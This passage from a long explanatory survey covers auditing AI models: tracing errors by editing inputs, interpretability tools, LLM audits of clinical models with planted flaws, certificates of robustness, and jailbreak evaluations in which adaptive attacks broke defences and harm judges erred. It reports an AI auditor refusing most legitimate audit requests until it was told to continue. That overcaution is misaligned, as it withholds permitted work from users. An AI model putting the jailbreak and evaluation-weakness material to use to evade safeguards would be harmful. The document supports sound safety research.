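A thorough investigation costs about \$1.90 in fees for the Claude models, and a lighter version with fewer experiments and smaller batches costs about \$0.90. Neither figure includes the cost of running the model under study. At these prices, developers can investigate thousands of errors that would each take a person a lot of time.

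The agents' explanations are often convincing, but Karvonen and colleagues expect many of them to be incomplete or partly wrong. For example, the agent reporting on `randomNum` rejected the idea that Gemma was avoiding mention of a bug to stay helpful. But the error rate halved when the agent asked Gemma to look for bugs, so the wording of the request also mattered.

The researchers therefore relied only on the measured results. They turned individual experiments into claims, such as "renaming the parameters would change the error rate by at least 30 percentage points". They counted a claim as true if the edit had moved the rate by at least 50 points and false if it had moved it by at most 15, and left out everything in between, so random variation is unlikely to have decided which claims were true. They also had an agent repeat each edit from a short description, and about 90% of the results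 replicated. They removed the roughly 10% of claims in which the edit had accidentally changed more than one thing.

Experiments of this kind can contradict a model's own account of its behaviour. In one case, Qwen3-8B, a small model that writes out its reasoning, had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 answers, and its reasoning mentioned the show's popularity. But the show was also first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in only four of 30 answers.

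Models can learn to predict how changes to their input will affect their answers. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always said that removing a hint from a question would change its answer, whether or not it would. After training on the results of CHIVE experiments, it predicted the effects of edits much better. However, a different model trained on the same results predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well. Qwen had apparently learned how it tends to behave, as an outside observer might, and there was no sign that it used special knowledge of its own workings.

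### Predicting the results from activations

If a tool that reads a model's internals reveals the cause of an error, its user should be able to predict which edits will remove the error. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders. A predictor model read one of Gemma's conversations and a claim about an edit, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also use one of the tools up to five times. The tools could only read activations, because a predictor that could change the prompt would run the experiment instead of predicting its result.

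The table shows the results for 1,294 claims. Each score is the chance that the predictor gives a true claim a higher probability than a false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
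| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The researchers got the same result with a second model under study, with more tool calls, and after an AI agent spent a night trying to improve the instructions for each tool.

The predictors did use what they read. For the `randomNum` error, the natural language autoencoder described Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed to the right cause. But in another case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a channel name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one,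 so the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference.

Karvonen and colleagues think the main problem is that the tools describe what a model represents, but not what causes what. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the predictor could already see both in the conversation. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly connected the two for only three of 479 true claims. Activations may not contain the connection, in which case a tool would have to examine the weights, or they may contain it and better tools could extract it.

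Developers don't need a tool to predict the result of an experiment they can easily run, so they use these tools for questions that are harder to test, such as whether a model knew it was hiding something. In a summary of the work, Karvonen and colleagues point out that even these uses often depend on an unstated counterfactual. Suppose a tool indicates that a model considered it legitimate to get around its permissions. This is reassuring only if the model would not have gotten around them had it considered that illegitimate. They still consider the tools valuable, but recommend treating any causal claim based on them as suggestive until an experiment supports it.

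### Auditing clinical models through queries

CHIVE's screening step relies on a second model to detect oddities in written answers. A medical prediction model returns only a number, which seldom looks wrong on its own, and an auditor may not have its weights or training data. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026) tested whether a language model could find hidden faults under these conditions.

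They trained eight models on the records of a large stroke trial. Four predicted death within six months, and four predicted death or dependency. Each model used 25 facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and drowsiness. Liu and Yang kept the eight clean models and made three flawed copies of each, with one of these flaws in each copy:

- The model underestimates the risk for a particular group, such as women who have lost half their field of vision.
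- An established risk factor, such as drowsiness, has the opposite of its usual effect.
- The predicted risk jumps at an arbitrary point, such as a blood pressure of 159.

The first and third kinds of flaw were large. They would turn a predicted risk of 50% into 27% or 73%.

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, which was not told that some of the prediction models had planted flaws. It could write code to make calculations and request predictions for imaginary patients, so it could compare, for example, two patients who differed only in whether they were drowsy. The prediction models always give the same answer to the same input, so one query per patient is enough. A typical audit took 16 minutes.

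Astra audited each model three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits of flawed models. All three misses were on the same model, whose flaw was the weakest of the reversals. The three audits of a model always agreed, so they count as one observation. Based on 24 models, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 80% to 99%.

Liu and Yang wrote a script to find the flaws, and it found all 24. The script had an advantage over Astra because Liu and Yang knew which three kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors. Astra had to design its own search and supply its own medical knowledge. But Astra's instructions also named the three kinds of flaw, so the experiment doesn't show what it would find without that help. In the experiments with dog-breed classifiers, people also did best when they were told what kind of fault to expect.

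Astra also reported many other problems. Liu and Yang decided beforehand how large an effect in the model had to be for a report to pass, and they could check 1,089 reports this way. After seeing that 60% failed, they sorted the failures into three groups.

| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Present in the model, but too small to pass | 412 | 38% |
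| True only for some patients | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Nearly all the effects in the second row were small steps in models designed to predict in steps. A typical one would raise a predicted risk from 50% to 54%, which few doctors would call a fault.

When Astra found the planted flaw, it listed that flaw first in 68 of 69 cases, so a busy reader could check only the first item. This doesn't work when the model has no serious flaw. Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models, and in 11 of those the first problem listed was not found in the model. A program can filter out such reports with a few more queries and no patient data.

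However, queries can't show whether a pattern that a model has actually learned is a mistake. Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, such as two symptoms that together raised the risk more than expected. Only 11% of these held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of facts. Astra had accurately described what the models learned, but most of it was noise.

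### Whether access to the weights helped

Astra also audited two of the clean models with access to their weights. The simplified formulas it wrote for them reproduced 95.1% of the variation in the predictions, compared with 94.7% when it could only query the models. Neither model had a planted flaw, so this comparison tests only how well Astra could describe them.

Liu and Yang's earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), compared access to a network's weights with queries alone for finding planted faults. The researchers trained networks on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. One network's training data recorded too few deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home. Astra found this group in all six audits, three with the weights and three without. In other networks, it had to find an invented relationship between laboratory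 values and death. With a tool for calculations, it found the relationship in all 39 attempts, on networks with up to 38,401 weights, and raised no false alarms in 21 attempts on networks without one. It did as well with queries alone as with the weights.

When Astra had the weights but no tool for calculations, it found the planted relationship in all 12 attempts on networks with 353 weights, but in only four of six on networks with 3,457. It also refused 17 of 21 requests to audit or repair a network, often on the grounds that the task had no unique answer. Adding a paragraph of instructions to choose a sensible interpretation and continue ended the refusals.

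These results seem to conflict with Pando, where gradient methods helped, but the agents there had only ten of the model's answers and could not ask for more. Liu and Yang suggest that whether gradient methods help depends on how much an auditor can calculate and how many queries it can make. That fits both experiments, but it may not hold for larger inputs, because an auditor cannot explore all possible photographs or prompts as thoroughly as it can explore 25 medical facts.

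### Explanations as proofs of robustness

Even a thorough set of queries leaves some combinations untested. One branch of research therefore defines an explanation as something that a computer can prove. In the version set out by Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, a set $S$ of input features explains the decision $f(x)$ if:

$$\forall x':\;\big(x'_i=x_i\text{ for every } i\in S\big)\;\Rightarrow\;f(x')=f(x)$$

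As long as the features in $S$ keep their values, changing the other features cannot alter the decision. Removing any feature from $S$ must also break this guarantee.

Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has a steady income and a clean credit record, or if the applicant has a guarantor:

$$\text{approve}=(\text{income}\wedge\text{record})\vee\text{guarantor}$$

The table shows the explanations for two applicants, along with the smallest sets of changes that would reverse each decision.

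| Applicant | Decision | Explanations | Changes that reverse the decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady income, poor record, no guarantor | Rejected | Record and guarantor together | Record alone, or guarantor alone |
| Steady income, clean record, guarantor | Approved | Guarantor alone, or income and record together | Income and guarantor together, or record and guarantor together |

The bank rejected the first applicant because of the poor record and the missing guarantor. With those two facts fixed, income makes no difference. Every explanation in the table shares at least one feature with every set of changes that would reverse the decision for the same applicant. This always holds, because if an explanation shared no feature with one of those sets, someone could make those changes and reverse the decision while the facts in the explanation stayed fixed.

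The second applicant's case shows how changing one thing at a time can miss a cause. Removing only the income, the clean record or the guarantor leaves the loan approved, so an investigator who tried each change separately might conclude that none of the three matters. Changing two at once would show that they do, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of features. With 25 features, there are 300 pairs and more than 33 million possible sets.

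The `randomNum` error, by contrast, mostly required both names. Renaming only `max` lowered the error rate by 70 percentage points and renaming only `min` lowered it by 80. These reductions add up to 150 points, but the original error rate was only 87%. Changing one thing at a time finds causes like these, but it doesn't show how much of the error each cause accounts for.

This definition of an explanation is closely related to adversarial robustness. For inputs such as pixels, researchers often add a distance limit and consider only inputs $x'$ with $d(x,x')\le\epsilon$. An explanation is then a set of features such that, if they are held fixed, there is no adversarial example within that distance. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) describes this set as an irreducible sufficient reason for the model to have no such example.

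This means that a program for finding adversarial examples can also produce explanations. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, describe a simple procedure:

1. Start with every feature fixed at its original value.
2. Free one feature, and search for an adversarial example that changes only the free features.
3. If there is one, fix that feature again. If there is none, leave it free.
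4. Repeat for each of the other features. Those still fixed at the end are the explanation.

For the second loan applicant, freeing income and then the record leaves the loan approved in every case. Freeing the guarantor as well allows a rejection, so the guarantor stays fixed and is the explanation. Going through the features in reverse order gives the other explanation, income and record together. The procedure is reliable only if the search can prove that no adversarial example exists. If the search merely fails to find one, the procedure may free a feature that matters.

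Izza and Marques-Silva doubt that anyone can certify a whole classifier as robust, since its answer has to change somewhere among the possible inputs. They think the tools for checking robustness are better used to produce explanations.

Exact explanations, which list feature values that together guarantee a prediction, are practical for small models. Ignatiev and colleagues computed them for 3,755 predictions by neural networks with at most 1,121 parameters. Reversing a prediction typically required changing just one feature, but an explanation typically contained 15, and human readers may learn little from a list that long.

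For larger networks, the proofs take too long. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reports that the best possible explanations are hard to compute for networks with more than a few dozen non-linear units. The usual response is to keep a feature fixed whenever the proof runs out of time, but on a network with about 230,000 such units, this produced an explanation that covered much of a handwritten digit. The paper's method instead separates the features that the program has shown to matter from those it could not decide about. For the same digit, only a few pixels were shown to matter, and they suggested a recognisable way to turn it into another digit. But the guarantee holds only if the undecided pixels also stay fixed, so the few pixels shown to matter are not a complete explanation.

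### Causes in the input and causes in the model

Changing the input can reveal what a model responds to, but not how it works inside. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, an essay on testing theories about neural networks, gives the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two programs that sort a list by different methods. Both always return the same output for the same input, so no experiment on inputs and outputs alone can distinguish them.

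Karvonen and colleagues accept this limit. They define an explanation as a testable claim about behaviour, not an account of the computation or training data that produced it. Such a claim is often enough for a user, who can avoid the `randomNum` error by choosing better names. A developer who wants to remove the error from the model may need more. When early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 switched languages, editing the input might have shown which wordings triggered the switch, but not that half-translated training data had caused it.

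These experiments also need an error that happens often enough to measure. CHIVE excludes behaviour that occurs in fewer than 30% of answers. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, two batches of 30 will almost always contain none, whatever the edit does. A search for failures can solve this by finding an input on which the failure is common. In the study that rephrased harmful requests, an investigator could start from a rewording that often produced a harmful answer, restore the original phrases one at a time, and test which of them makes the model refuse again.

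## What it shows when a search finds no failure

When a search finds no failure, developers have no error to trace, but they still have to decide how far to trust the model. That depends on how likely the search was to find a failure if one existed.

### Upper and lower limits

If a search finds a permitted change that makes a classifier call a bird a bicycle, the classifier is not robust on that picture, whatever later tests show. If the search finds nothing, either no such change exists or the search missed it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that one successful attack is enough to discredit a defence, but vindicating it requires showing that every possible attack fails.

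Robust accuracy measured by attacks is therefore an upper limit on the true figure. If a search fools a model on 40 of 100 pictures, the true robust accuracy is at most 60%, and it could be zero. A certificate, or proof of robustness, gives a limit from below. If a program can certify correct answers on 45 of the 100 pictures, the true robust accuracy is at least 45%. Mangal and colleagues describe both limits:

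$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under the attacks tried}$$

The gap between the limits can be wide. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest between programs that try to prove properties of networks. It includes results for two image classifiers of the same design, one wider than the other, when each pixel value can change by at most 2/255. The winning program had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 pictures.

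| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified | Undecided when time ran out | Range for true robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0% to 72.6% |
| Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3% to 74.6% |

The standard classifier has the higher certified accuracy, but the ranges overlap, so these results don't establish which of the two is more robust.

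Without a certificate, a search that finds nothing can still be good evidence. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the search, that the model has a weakness, and $s$ the chance that the search would find it. After a search that finds nothing, the probability of a weakness is:

$$P(\text{weakness}\mid\text{nothing found})=\frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s)+1-\pi}$$

Suppose the prior probability of a weakness, $\pi$, is 50%. If a search that had a 90% chance of finding an existing weakness finds nothing, the probability falls to 9%. If the search had only a 20% chance, the probability falls only to 44%, so the tester has learned very little.

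Nobody knows $s$ for a new system. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying a new attack on defences that other researchers have already broken, and on models that the tester has broken on purpose. An attack that fails there is useless. Success shows that it can find familiar weaknesses, but a new defence may have an unfamiliar one.

### Why weak tests find nothing

Most searches for adversarial examples follow the gradient, the rate at which the model's score changes with each input value. This works well as long as the gradient points towards an error.

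The linear bird classifier from the beginning shows how a gradient-based search can miss a failure. Suppose a developer makes the classifier report only +1 for "bird" and −1 for "bicycle" instead of its score. A tiny change to the picture then leaves the output at exactly +1, so the gradient is zero and a search that follows it never moves. The classifier seems robust, but the altered picture that fooled the old version also fools this one.

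Athalye and colleagues call this effect obfuscated gradients when it follows from the design of a defence. The gradient may be missing or wrong, change at random from one run to the next, or be too small or too large to use. Developers sometimes cause this without noticing, and then mistake a failed search for evidence that their defence works.

A tester should be suspicious if a black-box attack does better than a white-box one, or if random changes find errors that a directed search misses. A search of many small steps should beat a single step, and larger permitted changes should lead to more errors. With no limit on the changes, every attack should succeed, since the attacker could replace a picture of a bird with one of a bicycle.

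Researchers soon began to treat these five checks as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the checks miss some cases of hidden gradients, so a clean result is not conclusive. Athalye and colleagues had made the same point when they proposed the checks.

A search can also miss failures because it wasn't designed for the system under test. Carlini and colleagues explain that existing attacks were developed and tuned against older defences, so there is a good chance they will work badly on a new one. They want evaluators to use adaptive attacks, which take the details of the defence into account, and they consider results without them to be of very limited use. Testing a model with the attack used to train it is especially misleading, because the model may have learned to resist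 only that attack.

The third common problem is stopping too early. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of search steps to see whether the attack succeeds more often. If it does, the original search was too short. They also recommend combining attacks picture by picture. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on 30 of 100 pictures, with ten pictures in common. The model's robust accuracy appears to be 70% if only one attack is used, but only 50% of the pictures survive both.

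### Image defences that scored well and then collapsed

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers argued that their defence was robust to white-box attacks, but none offered a proof. Seven of the defences relied on hidden gradients. Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of these seven and, within the limits each paper had set, defeated six completely and one partly.

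Four of the seven methods had 0% accuracy under the new attacks, and two others had 5% and 9%. The last kept 55%, but the principle behind it had 0% accuracy, and it did better in practice only because imperfections hindered the best attack. These figures are for the methods alone, though some papers had combined theirs with adversarial training (training a model on the failures that a search has found).

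The two defences that did not hide gradients were both forms of adversarial training. One kept 47% accuracy under attack, which was consistent with the claims in its paper, and the other kept 15%.

The same mistake kept appearing in later work. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Nicholas Carlini described a defence published at a top computer security conference. The classifier was 92% accurate on ordinary pictures and nearly 100% accurate when Carlini ran the attack that came with the published code. An attack should lower accuracy, so this one was clearly not working. After Carlini changed one character of the attack code, accuracy fell to 5%.

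Carlini added that even the best defences had improved little on the standard test in the four years after 2020, although researchers had written more than 9,000 papers on the subject in a decade. Researchers know how to measure robustness better in image classifiers than in other kinds of model, which makes these repeated errors more worrying for the others.

### The same pattern in language models

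The same thing has happened in evaluations of language models. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nasr and colleagues tested 12 recent defences in 2025 with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the papers that introduced the defences had reported failure rates close to zero. Ehghaghi and colleagues note that defences with such low rates have often been tested only against a fixed set of prompts, or with a weak search that ignored the defence.

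Carlini expects language models to be harder to evaluate than image classifiers. A tester can compare a picture's label with the correct one, but no formula can determine whether an answer explains how to build a bomb. Text also changes in jumps, from one word to another, so a search can't follow a gradient as easily. Carlini could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, but thought nobody knew how to do this for a language model. Language models may be easier to defend, because an attacker has fewer choices with words than with pixels, but without a reliable test nobody could tell whether a defence had succeeded.

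### When the judge makes mistakes

An attack on a language model may produce thousands of answers, too many for people to read, so evaluators usually have another language model, called a judge, decide which are harmful. If the judge is wrong, an attack counted as successful may not have produced a harmful answer.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from a standard collection and used five attack methods on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. One automatic judge screened the answers, and people then rated 6,642 answers that it had flagged as harmful. They used a scale from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), where 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers then compared four other automatic judges with the human ratings, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers so that guessing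 would be right half the time.

On average, the four judges did only slightly better than guessing. When the requests contained no attack, one judge correctly judged 45% of one model's answers and 58% of another's. Making a judge stricter or more lenient did not solve the problem. On answers from one model, a judge called JailJudge scored a harmful answer higher than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Asking several judges didn't help much either, because on some requests nearly all of them made the same mistake.

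The first judge had also raised many false alarms. The paper gives both 22% and 78% as the share of flagged answers that were really harmful, but only 22% is consistent with its report that answers became less common with each step up the scale.

False alarms matter most for attacks that try many times. One method in the study produced up to 10,000 answers per request, and an evaluator normally counts the attack as successful if the judge flags any of them. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, it will raise about ten false alarms among 10,000 harmless answers. The chance that it raises none, so that the attack is correctly counted as a failure, is less than one in 10,000.

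To correct for this, the researchers multiplied each success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that were really harmful. With a reported success rate of 80% and a precision of 25%, the corrected rate would be 20%. In one comparison, the method that sampled so many answers had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it.

The researchers also recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. At a precision of 25%, one flagged answer is probably a false alarm, but among ten there is a 94% chance that at least one is harmful, if the judge's mistakes are independent. If the judge misinterprets the request, all ten may be false alarms.

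People rated only answers that the first judge had flagged. This leaves out most of the plain refusals that any judge could recognise, so judges may still do better than a coin toss across all answers. The study also could not count the harmful answers that the first judge had missed, so it is better evidence about attacks that seem to succeed than about searches that find nothing, where missed failures are the main concern.

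Choosing requests that are easier to judge is only a partial solution. Selecting the 41 requests on which the judges did best raised their average accuracy to 70%, but evaluators who use only such requests may overlook subtler harms, such as propaganda.

### How much the attacker spent

Every search uses a limited amount of computation, and a model that survives one search may fail another that uses more. Most evaluations of language models limit the number of tries. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that this hides large differences, because one try can require far more computation than another. They propose measuring attacks by the number of arithmetic operations they require, as cryptographers measure the work needed to break a code.

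They tested ten models with three attack methods that require different amounts of computation, allowing up to ten steps per request. The table shows results for three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model, on 200 harmful requests. The "cost" is the average computation per request, in trillions of operations, at which the attack had succeeded on half the requests.

| Parameters | Expensive method: cost | Expensive method: success after ten steps | Cheap method: cost | Cheap method: success after ten steps |
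| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the resources needed for an attack rose 20-fold with the more demanding method but only 2.8-fold with the less demanding one. A developer who tested with only the more demanding method might conclude that larger models are much safer, but an attacker could use the other method.

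Model size explains most of the 20-fold increase in computation. The largest model has 14 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each run takes about 14 times as much computation. The number of steps needed rose much less than the total computation.

The choice of attack method can even reverse which of two models looks more robust. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. This training lowered the success rate of a medium-compute method from 98% to 75% and hardly affected that of a low-compute method (86% and 83%). But a high-compute method succeeded more often against the version with extra training, at 67% instead of 36%. The researchers suggest this happened because the safety training used ordinary language, while the high-compute method produces text that looks nothing like it.

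Another comparison followed Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, through three stages of training after it had learned to predict text. The low-compute method succeeded on 50% of requests after the first stage, 67% after the second and 90% after the third. Developers usually release the final version, which in this case was the easiest to attack this way.

A measured cost has the same weakness as a measured success rate, because someone may find a cheaper attack. It is therefore only an upper limit on what an attacker would have to spend. Where an attack never reached a 50% success rate, the paper lists the cost as infinite, but this means only that ten steps were not enough. The study also did not adapt its attacks to particular defences and relied on an automatic judge, so the exact success rates are uncertain. That uncertainty does not affect its general point that finding no failures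 in ten tries means little unless we know what each try involved.

### Certificates from interval bounds

A certificate avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on a search for bad inputs. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, tracks the lowest and highest values each number in a network could take.

Consider a very small network with two inputs. An adversary may choose any $x_1$ between 0.6 and 0.8 and any $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3. The network computes two intermediate values and an output $y$:

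$$h_1=\max(0,\;x_1-x_2)\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2-1)\qquad y=h_1-2h_2$$

The program works through the network one step at a time:

1. The difference $x_1-x_2$ is smallest at $0.6-0.3=0.3$ and largest at $0.8-0.1=0.7$, so $h_1$ lies between 0.3 and 0.7.
2. The sum $x_1+x_2-1$ lies between −0.3 and 0.1. Negative values become zero, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 0.1.
3. The output is lowest when $h_1$ is as small as possible and $h_2$ as large as possible, so $y$ is at least $0.3-2\times0.1=0.1$.

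This proves, without testing any inputs, that no permitted input can push the output below 0.1. In a classifier, $y$ might be the score for "bird" minus the score for "bicycle". A lower bound above zero would then prove that the adversary cannot change the answer from "bird" to "bicycle".

But the bound is too pessimistic. $h_1$ is 0.3 only when $x_1$ is 0.6, and $h_2$ is 0.1 only when $x_1$ is 0.8. These can't both happen at once, but the program treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as independent even though both depend on $x_1$. The true minimum of the output is 0.3. If the specification requires at least 0.2, the network meets it, but this calculation cannot prove it.

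Kohli and colleagues describe this kind of method as sound but incomplete, meaning that it never certifies a false claim but may fail to certify a true one. Failing to find a proof therefore does not show that the model is unsafe, just as failing to find an error does not show that it is safe.

The program can get a tighter bound by splitting the range of $x_1$ in two. If $x_1$ is between 0.6 and 0.7, then $h_1$ is at least 0.3 and $h_2$ is always zero, so the output is at least 0.3. If $x_1$ is between 0.7 and 0.8, then $h_1$ is at least 0.4 and $h_2$ is at most 0.1, so the output is at least 0.2. Every permitted input falls into one of these cases, which proves that the output meets the requirement of 0.2.

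A complete method runs until it finds a proof or a counterexample, which can take an enormous amount of time. Splitting the range of each input once gives four cases for two inputs, but $2^{3{,}072}$ for the small colour picture used earlier. The best programs in the 2026 competition combine tighter bounds with a careful choice of what to split, but they still sometimes run out of time.

### What certificates can cover today

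The table shows some of the problems that entrants in the 2026 competition had to solve, as listed by Ladner and colleagues. The sizes are those of the competition's networks, but the programs did not prove every property of every network.

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor aircraft | 275 | The controller keeps the aircraft stable within a given range of states |
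| Sentence classifier | About 4,000 | Every point in a region around a sentence's rewordings gets the right label |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if each pixel value changes by at most 1/255 |
| Model that predicts power-grid settings | 4,000 to 680,000 | The settings exceed physical limits by no more than a set tolerance |
| Photograph classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when between one and all 150,528 pixel values change slightly |

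Some other properties required that a larger input never lead to a smaller prediction, or that labels stay correct when a camera moves, in one example by a hundredth of a millimetre. In the main part of the competition, the winning program proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182 others.

A network's design matters more than its size. The vision transformers in the table belong to the same family of networks as today's large language models, but the organisers of that test had to make them unusually shallow and narrow. None of the listed properties comes close to "the chatbot never gives harmful instructions".

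Much larger networks can have certificates if their developers plan for it. One approach limits how fast the output can change. If the score $f(x)$ changes by at most $K$ for each unit of distance that the input moves, the answer cannot change within this distance:

$$r=\frac{|f(x)|}{K}$$

Distance here means the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For the linear bird classifier, $K$ is $0.01\times\sqrt{3{,}072}\approx0.554$ and the score is 0.2, so no change shorter than 0.36 can alter the answer. This bound is exact for a linear classifier. For a deep network, developers multiply the values of $K$ for all the layers, and the product can be so large that the bound is useless. Ten layers with a $K$ of 2 each give a product of 1,024, even if the network's output never changes that fast. *LiST* (2026) notes that the certified distance is only a lower limit on the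 true one and that computing the exact $K$ is too hard in general.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this with a network in which no layer can enlarge a difference, so $K$ is 1 throughout. Earlier networks of this kind mostly had at most 32 million parameters. The new ones have between one and two billion, and improve certified accuracy on ImageNet photographs by up to 8% at a distance of 1. But a distance of 1 is still very small, less than one brightness step per pixel value when spread evenly over all 150,528. The method also works only for networks designed this way, so it doesn't help existing models.

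Another approach adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the model's most common answer. Mangal and colleagues explain that the resulting guarantee holds only with high probability, usually at least 99.9%. The method also requires running the model so many times that researchers typically test it on just 1% of the standard ImageNet validation images.

### Errors in the proofs

The programs that produce certificates can have bugs too. Eight of the 13 programs in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong result or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and an early prototype did so 955 times. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they notice a false proof only if another program finds a counterexample. For this reason, some test problems have known answers.

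A subtler problem is that many proofs assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers as they run a network. An input very close to the limit may therefore pass in exact arithmetic but fail on a particular machine. Ladner and colleagues used one set version of the software to check counterexamples, which makes the results repeatable but does not remove the uncertainty. The organisers want every program eventually to supply a proof that another program can check.

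### Is certification worth the effort?

Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs to searches where proofs are possible, but they point out that a certificate usually covers only small changes to one input and proves nothing about any other. They also wrote in 2019 that the best defences without proofs often had far higher estimated robustness than those with proofs. That comparison favours the defences without proofs, because it compares an upper limit on their robustness with a lower limit for the defences that have proofs.

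Mangal and colleagues give two answers to the objection about individual inputs. Developers can certify a random sample and use statistics to generalise. In the competition's example, 60.3% of 10,000 pictures had certificates for the wide network, which gives 95% confidence that at least 59% of new pictures from the same source would have them too. Alternatively, a system with a backup can check each input as it arrives, so that the certificate applies to the input the system is handling.

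They concede that certifying an existing network is often impractical. In a 2021 competition, the best programs could take up to five minutes per case to settle 80% of the cases on a small network. They therefore think certification is useful mainly when developers train a network with a fast method of proof in mind. Its great advantage is that a correct proof also covers attacks nobody has invented yet, so it ends the cycle of researchers publishing defences and others breaking them.

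In the slides *Robust ML*, Mądry recommends "Monitoring (& auditing)—not certification". Mądry co-developed the form of adversarial training that kept 47% accuracy in the tests by Athalye and colleagues, so the recommendation doesn't come from a belief that robustness research has failed. The objection to certification is that a proof needs a precise specification, which developers seldom have because nobody can list everything that might vary in a real scene. People use machine learning largely because they can't write down the rules for a task, so demanding a complete specification defeats the purpose of using it.

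Mądry would instead give people better tools to notice and correct problems. One looks for consistent patterns in a model's errors, such as a classifier's tendency to recognise cats indoors but often miss them outdoors. Another estimates which training examples most influenced a particular answer. These tools can reveal problems that no specification covered, which a certificate cannot do.

Engineers can state what a controller with a handful of inputs must never do, and a proof that it never does those things is worth having even if it takes days. Nobody can state this for a chatbot, so for now its developers have to rely on audits and monitoring. An audit is a search, and one that finds nothing gives only an upper limit on robustness, because it may have missed failures. Monitoring detects failures only as they happen, so it works best where someone can still undo the damage.

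## Whether repairing the failures found makes a model reliable

When an audit finds failures, developers usually train the model on them. The model then tends to get those inputs right, but it may still fail on similar ones. For example, a filter that has learned to catch one description of a stabbing may miss a similar one.

### Training on the failures that a search finds

In adversarial training, developers search for inputs on which the model fails, add them to the training data with the correct answers, retrain the model, and repeat the process. They have to search again each time because retraining changes the model's parameters, and so changes which inputs cause errors.

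*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which Mądry co-wrote, expresses the goal as one problem inside another:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x'\,:\,d(x,x')\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

Everything after $\min_\theta$ is the expected worst-case loss, the first of the two measures of robustness defined earlier. The $\max$ is the search for the most damaging permitted change to each ordinary input. The $\min$ is the repair, which selects the parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average of these worst losses.

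For the linear bird classifier, the search for the worst permitted change has an exact answer. That change lowers the score by about 0.307, which was enough to switch the label of a picture that scored 0.2 from bird to bicycle. Suppose retraining raises the picture's score to 0.35 and leaves the sum of the weights' sizes unchanged, so that the worst change still lowers the score by the same amount. The worst altered picture now scores about 0.043 and is still labelled a bird, so every other permitted alteration of this picture is too.

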